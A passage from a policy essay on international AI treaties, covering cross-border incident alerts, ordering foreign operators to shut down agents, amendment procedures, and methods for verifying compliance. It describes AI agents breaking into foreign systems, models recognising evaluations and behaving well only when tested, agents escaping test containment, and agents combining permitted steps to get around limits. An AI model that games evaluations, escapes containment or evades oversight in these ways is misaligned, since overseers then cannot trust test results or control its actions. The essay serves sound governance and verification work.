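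Even the United States and China may accept a clause like this. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that China had not yet said whether it accepted. The two presidents then ended their summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The nuclear convention solved the staffing problem with a list of telephone contacts, and an AI agreement could do the same.

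### Stopping an agent abroad and keeping the evidence

A country that receives a warning may not be able to stop the agent, because its servers are in another country. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lets a state ask any other party for help. The state it asks must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it doesn't have to agree. The requesting state directs the work on its own territory and normally can't sue the helpers for damage they cause there.

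A duty merely to consider a request for help suits a reactor fire, where the experts travel to the accident. It is too weak for agents, because the most useful help is usually an order from the assisting state to a company in its own country. If the request includes logs that identify the agents, the assisting state should have to make the operator block their access to the victim's systems within hours. If blocking doesn't work, the state should order the operator to shut the agents down completely.

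The duty to shut down an agent at another state's request must have exceptions. Stopping an agent that runs a hospital's ventilation could do more harm than the intrusion that prompted the request, so the operator should be able to switch to manual control first. A government could also use false requests to disrupt a foreign competitor. To guard against this, the treaty could allow a quick appeal after the order and make the requesting state pay for a shutdown it obtained with false evidence.

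Shutting down the servers can also destroy evidence, so the operator should first copy the agents' memory, instructions, tool settings and logs, unless the delay would let the agents do more damage. The operator should also keep the exact version of the model, since investigators can't reproduce the agents' decisions without it. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime offers a precedent for preserving evidence. A party can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request, and each party has a contact point available 24 hours a day.

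An AI treaty could divide investigations as aviation rules do. The state where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the states that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative. If a Canadian company's AI agents broke into a Norwegian hospital's systems, Norway would lead the investigation and Canada could send a representative with access to the developer's staff. *Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots and other machines, sensibly proposes judging such cooperation by whether investigators can trace responsibility across companies and borders without exposing sensitive information unnecessarily. The nuclear assistance convention already limits the use of confidential information to the assistance itself. An AI treaty would also have to allow investigators to use such information, but it could forbid passing trade secrets to the developer's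 competitors.

### An institution that can update its own rules

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines framework conventions, in which states first agree on general duties and then add detailed protocols, as in climate treaties. Agreeing on general duties is easier because governments don't have to settle every detail, but they may never add the protocols. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the paper therefore recommends listing the planned protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them.

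A stronger option is an agency with inspectors, like the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's first guidelines on inspections covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its powers grew later, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it. Critics argue that governments agree less about the risks of AI than they did about nuclear weapons, and that software is harder to track than uranium. Both objections are reasons to start with a small agency.

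Where to put the agency is partly a political choice. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the UN. A Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher led the project, with contributors from Alibaba and Tencent, so China might find a UN body easier to accept. The conditional treaty relies on a network of national safety institutes, which have more technical staff but represent fewer countries. An agreement could use both, with a small UN secretariat to keep the contact list, pass on notices and publish reports, and the institutes to write and run the tests.

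Updating the rules is harder. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. After four years, developers would need only 1/64 as much, so a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10²³ to cover the same ability. The proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from revisions every year to revisions every couple of months.

The nuclear notification convention would be a poor model for amending the agreement. A majority of parties must ask for a conference, two thirds of all parties must adopt the change, and the change then binds only the states that accept it. Aviation has a faster method. The governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts changes to the technical annexes by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states object. A country that can't follow a new standard must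 tell the others how its rules differ.

An AI treaty could keep the main duties in its articles, which would need ratification to change, and put thresholds, test methods and the list of reportable events in annexes. The institutes would propose changes to the annexes, and a council of states would adopt them. To reassure governments, the treaty should forbid the council from creating new kinds of duty through an annex. For example, the council could add a type of hacking tool to the definition of dangerous access, but it couldn't require a licence for every agent.

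Relaxing a rule needs as much care as tightening one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a period without incidents is only weak evidence that fewer limits would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents deliberately. The council should therefore consider test results as well as the number of incidents.

### Who joins and who stays out

The nuclear notification convention entered into force only a month after it opened for signature, once three states, Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway, had agreed to be bound. Other countries could join later. The clauses on notification and assistance in an AI treaty could start the same way, because even a few countries would benefit from warning each other. Costly limits on training could wait until both the United States and China had joined.

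Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. They cite research that found treaties more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. One proposal they review would certify countries that meet international standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A treaty on agents could be more selective. Banks and public services in member countries could automatically accept agents registered in other member countries, while operators from non-member countries would need a local representative and insurance.

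Countries outside the agreement should still have a right to be warned, since their computers may spread the damage. Under the nuclear convention, the IAEA informs any state that may be affected, whether or not it has joined. Members that have no nuclear activities but border a non-member with a nuclear programme can also ask for help planning radiation monitoring. AI agents can reach any country over the internet, so an AI agency could help all members detect agents from non-member countries.

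A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but banning such models would hurt researchers, small companies and countries that can't afford to train their own. A better clause would require developers to test each model without its safeguards before release, because users can remove them. If the model were too dangerous in that form, the developer could offer access through its own servers instead. For models that pass, operators' duties would cover later use, including the 5,000 copies in the earlier example. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) discusses the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology if they accept international safeguards. An AI treaty could similarly offer its members computing power and models if they keep the rules.

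Poorer states may lack the staff to answer warnings around the clock. The nuclear assistance convention asks those giving help to consider the needs of developing countries when deciding whether to charge, and allows them to waive the costs. An AI treaty should go further and fund shared regional centres, which Scholefield and colleagues also mention for testing. Countries that host more computing power could pay more.

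### The clauses applied to the 2026 incident

If these clauses had bound OpenAI and the United States in spring 2026, the time limit for a first notice would have started with the warning signs in late May. The American authority and the treaty's secretariat would have known about the signs by about the end of the month, roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Preparing the notice would probably also have alerted OpenAI's leaders to them. Australia would have learned of the breach of its health portal within a day of OpenAI's discovery instead of a month later. The clauses would have helped less in July. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so the break-in might not have counted as a cross-border incident unless the agents seemed likely to go further. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the secretariat could have asked every developer to check its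 logs, and OpenAI might have recognised its own agents a few days sooner. In the week before that disclosure, a duty to notify would probably have made no difference, because OpenAI's security team didn't yet know about the attack.

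## How compliance with an agreement could be verified

A treaty can deter cheating only if the other parties have a fair chance of noticing it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. "No test agent had internet access in March" is concrete enough to check, unlike "our agents are safe."

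### Why agents are harder to check than training runs

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. So many chips need a large building and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have a good idea of where to look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only uses of AI on this scale.

A small company can download a model, connect it to tools and have agents working the same afternoon, without doing any training itself. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that a system's abilities increasingly come from what happens after training, such as adding tools and memory or letting the model compute for longer on each problem. Counting chips wouldn't reveal a new tool or permission, because adding one doesn't change the number of chips.

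In the earlier example, 5,000 copies of a small open model search hospital websites for flaws. Writing their text takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ at best, so 40 of them would be enough even at a tenth of their top speed. Reading the websites would take more chips, but probably far fewer than the thousands that a large training run needs.

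Counting the agents that exist is also hard. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that an agent may exist only for a single task. It adds that a control system that oversees only the agents it knows about covers "the compliant subset" and misses the non-compliant agents, which are of more concern.

### Six methods and the secrets they expose

| Method | What inspectors examine | Secrets at stake | Does it work today? |
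|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Sales records, power use, satellite images and the sites themselves | How much computing power a country has, and possibly what it is for | Yes for large sites, but not for confirming what the chips are doing |
| Independent evaluation | The behaviour of a model, or of a group of agents with its tools | The model's abilities, and its weights if evaluators get full access | Partly, because the methods are immature |
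| Audits of developers | Safety plans, security, decisions and staff training | Security weaknesses and unreleased products | Yes for basic audits, no for the most demanding ones |
| Inspection of action records | Logs of what agents did and with whose permission | Customers' data, passwords and business plans | Partly, because outsiders can't confirm that a log is complete |
| Whistleblower channels | Employees' statements and documents | Anything the employee knows, and the employee's identity | Yes, but results are unpredictable |
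| Shared incident data | Reports from developers, victims and governments | Unrepaired security flaws | Partly, because countries define incidents differently |

Fear of revealing secrets to inspectors has prevented agreements before. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections were needed because underground tests couldn't always be distinguished from earthquakes on seismographs, but every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) expects AI to make this problem worse, because better analysis lets inspectors infer more secrets, as well as detect more violations, from the same data.

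### Counting chips and data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure that supervised chips aren't used to break the rules. New chips are fairly easy to track because very few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

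Finding hidden chips is harder. Researchers have traced about 78% of the world's leading AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. A catalogue of large data centres compiled from public sources covers only 15% of the chips.

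Satellites work well for finding sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because these sites need cooling equipment that is rare on buildings of their size. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, so the 5,000 agents in the example could run in a car park without attracting attention. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

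Chips also move after sale. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, assesses technology for locating them as a response to large-scale smuggling. Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is doing. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests the third idea with recordings of the electrical current in an Nvidia chip. The recordings include training runs hidden among work that an operator had declared as serving users.

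Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all three until there is substantial further research. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert dated 1 December 2026, still described the tools as unready. If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful, because physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology.

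For agents, the most useful place to measure may be the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic on this connection as evidence of how a data centre uses its computers. The same records could help to check containment. If a developer declares that a test cluster is offline, any outside traffic is a violation, which inspectors could identify without reading the traffic. This wouldn't work if the cluster also served customers, because the agents' traffic would be mixed with the customers' traffic.

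### What a test result is worth

Independent evaluators can show that a model is able to break into a computer, or that a group of agents ignored a planted error, but they can't show that a model or a group of agents is safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI safety institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently serve as certification, and note that rewording a prompt can greatly change a score. Evaluators also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. Ansari found that major cloud providers produce evaluation reports but don't sign them cryptographically, so a foreign government would have to trust the company.

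Tests are also less reliable because models can often recognise them, which can change how the models behave (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). Suppose 20% of models would break the rules in real work, and a test catches 90% of these and never fails a compliant model. A model that passes has only a 2.4% chance of being a rule-breaker. If the rule-breakers recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and the chance after a pass rises to 12%, which isn't much better than the 20% before the test.

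A model that recognises a test may follow the rules only while it is being tested, so a treaty shouldn't let a pass end containment or monitoring. It could still let a failure trigger restrictions, since the model did break the rules. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Tests that closely resemble ordinary work would help, as would comparing the results with records of what the agents later did in real use.

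### Auditing the developer

An auditor can ask who receives an alarm, who has the authority to stop a test, and whether anyone has practised stopping one. None of these questions requires predicting a model's behaviour. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. An audit in June 2026 might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the warning signs from May, if the auditor had talked to the right team.

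Audits are less effective when a company hides a whole project, and a company can fully comply with a bad safety plan. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts audits into four levels by how much assurance they provide. The highest level involves short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

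*Frontier AI Auditing* also discusses the risks of companies paying their own auditors. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has an incentive to be lenient. A treaty body could instead collect the fees and choose the auditors, which would cost companies no more and remove most of that incentive.

### Reading the records

Logs give inspectors the most direct evidence of what agents did. According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google already sign some of the reasoning or tool requests that their models produce so that their own systems can detect tampering, but outsiders can't yet check the signatures. Ansari considers signing particularly suitable for a treaty because countries could agree on whose signatures to accept and how to verify them.

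Signatures don't prove that a log is complete. Inspectors also have to read the entries together, because an agent can get around a limit on information by combining the results of two steps that were each permitted (*Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, 2026).

Companies may also delete logs too soon. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to monitor customers for abuse for 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. If suspicions about a customer's agents took four months to surface, as they did in the RubyGems case, the logs might already be gone. An agreement should set a minimum retention period, perhaps a year for agents with dangerous access.

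Verification is weakest against a government that runs agents on its own computers. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems in use, and found that 17 were inadequate against such a government and three offered partial protection. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, but the reasoning is convincing. Most of the methods rely on the platform's owner to run the meters, filters and logs honestly, and here the owner would be the government.

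### Employees and incident reports

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to implement. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of 200 people working on a secret training run has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If only three people run a secret group of agents, the chance is about 3%. Whistleblowers are therefore much more useful for checking large projects than small ones, which satellites also fail to detect.

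Comparing incident reports from victims and developers can help estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose that victims report 40 intrusions by agents in a year, developers report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. If the two groups notice intrusions independently, victims find two thirds of the cases that developers know about, so they probably find two thirds of all cases. That makes the estimated total 60, and since the two lists together contain 50, about 10 went unreported. The true number is probably higher, because victims and developers are both more likely to notice a dramatic attack than a quiet one. A treaty's secretariat can use this method to track whether reporting is getting better or worse, but not to identify which developers failed to report.

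### Nuclear safeguards and financial supervision

Supporters of AI treaties often take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), warns that these supporters tend to confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that nuclear material in civilian programmes stays there, and tries to detect in time if anyone diverts enough of it for a weapon. In arms control, states check whether their rivals keep to agreed limits, sometimes with intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to both have been political.

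The IAEA's method depends on counting nuclear material. If a plant's records show 500 kilograms and inspectors find 490, they know something is wrong. Chips can be counted too, so the method suits limits on large training runs and duties to declare data centres. It doesn't work for model weights, because a thief can copy them without removing the original, which leaves the count unchanged.

Financial supervision is a better model for most duties concerning agents. Supervisors can't follow every payment, so they examine whether a bank knows its customers, watches for unusual transactions and reports suspicious ones. Ansari notes that the international system against money laundering took thirty years to build and now covers more than 200 jurisdictions, which evaluate each other's performance. Inspectors could similarly examine how a developer contains test agents, or how an operator keeps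 logs and limits permissions. Cloud companies could monitor their customers and report suspicious activity, as banks do, since they know who their customers are and how much computing power each uses.

Financial supervision is a good model for overseeing companies that operate openly, but it is poorly suited to finding those that don't. Money launderers usually need a bank at some point, while someone with a downloaded model and 40 chips doesn't need a cloud company.

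### Staff and powers

The EU has some of the strongest legal powers over AI developers but few people to use them. The Commission can now carry out its own evaluations and request access to models, but its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each of the more than 30 companies the Commission sent questions to in August. A single group test with realistic tools could occupy several staff for weeks.

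California relies more on companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under SB 53 companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The paper concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The number of inspectors a treaty needs depends mostly on the size of the smallest sites it covers. Suppose two inspectors spend a week at each data centre twice a year, and each inspector does 40 of these weeks a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which would require between 34 and 133 inspectors. The same source estimates 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, which would require 1,000 to 3,000 inspectors. These numbers are rough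 because the estimate dates from 2023 and includes many data centres that do no AI work. But they suggest that an agency not much larger than the EU's unit could visit the biggest sites, while nobody could inspect every place where agents might run.

### Treaty duties from easy to hard to verify

This ranking assumes that inspectors receive the access the treaty promises them.

1. Passing national laws and naming a contact point. Anyone can read the law, and another government can ring the number at three in the morning.
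2. Declaring large data centres. Inspectors can compare the declaration with chip sales, and satellites can find most sites above 10 megawatts unless a state works hard to hide them.
3. Being able to stop known agents. An inspector can order a drill without warning and time it, though a drill reveals nothing about agents that the operator hasn't declared.
4. Warning foreign victims. The victim's own logs show when the intrusion happened, and the developer's records should show when staff found out. The check fails if the victim never notices.
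5. Testing models and groups of agents before release. Inspectors can observe the tests, but they also have to confirm that the developer releases the same system, and a pass proves little.
6. Keeping training runs below a limit. The large clusters are mostly known, but without constant physical access inspectors can't yet reliably confirm what the chips are computing.
7. Containing agents during tests. An escape may last only minutes, and most of the evidence belongs to the developer. Traffic records help if the test cluster is separate from everything else.
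8. Keeping logs and limiting permissions. There are too many operators to visit, and permissions can change daily, so supervisors would have to examine a sample.
9. Reporting near misses. There is no outside victim to contradict a company that stays silent, which leaves audits and whistleblowers.
10. Not running dangerous agents in secret. A few people with a few dozen chips can break this rule, and none of the six methods would reliably find them before the agents did any damage.
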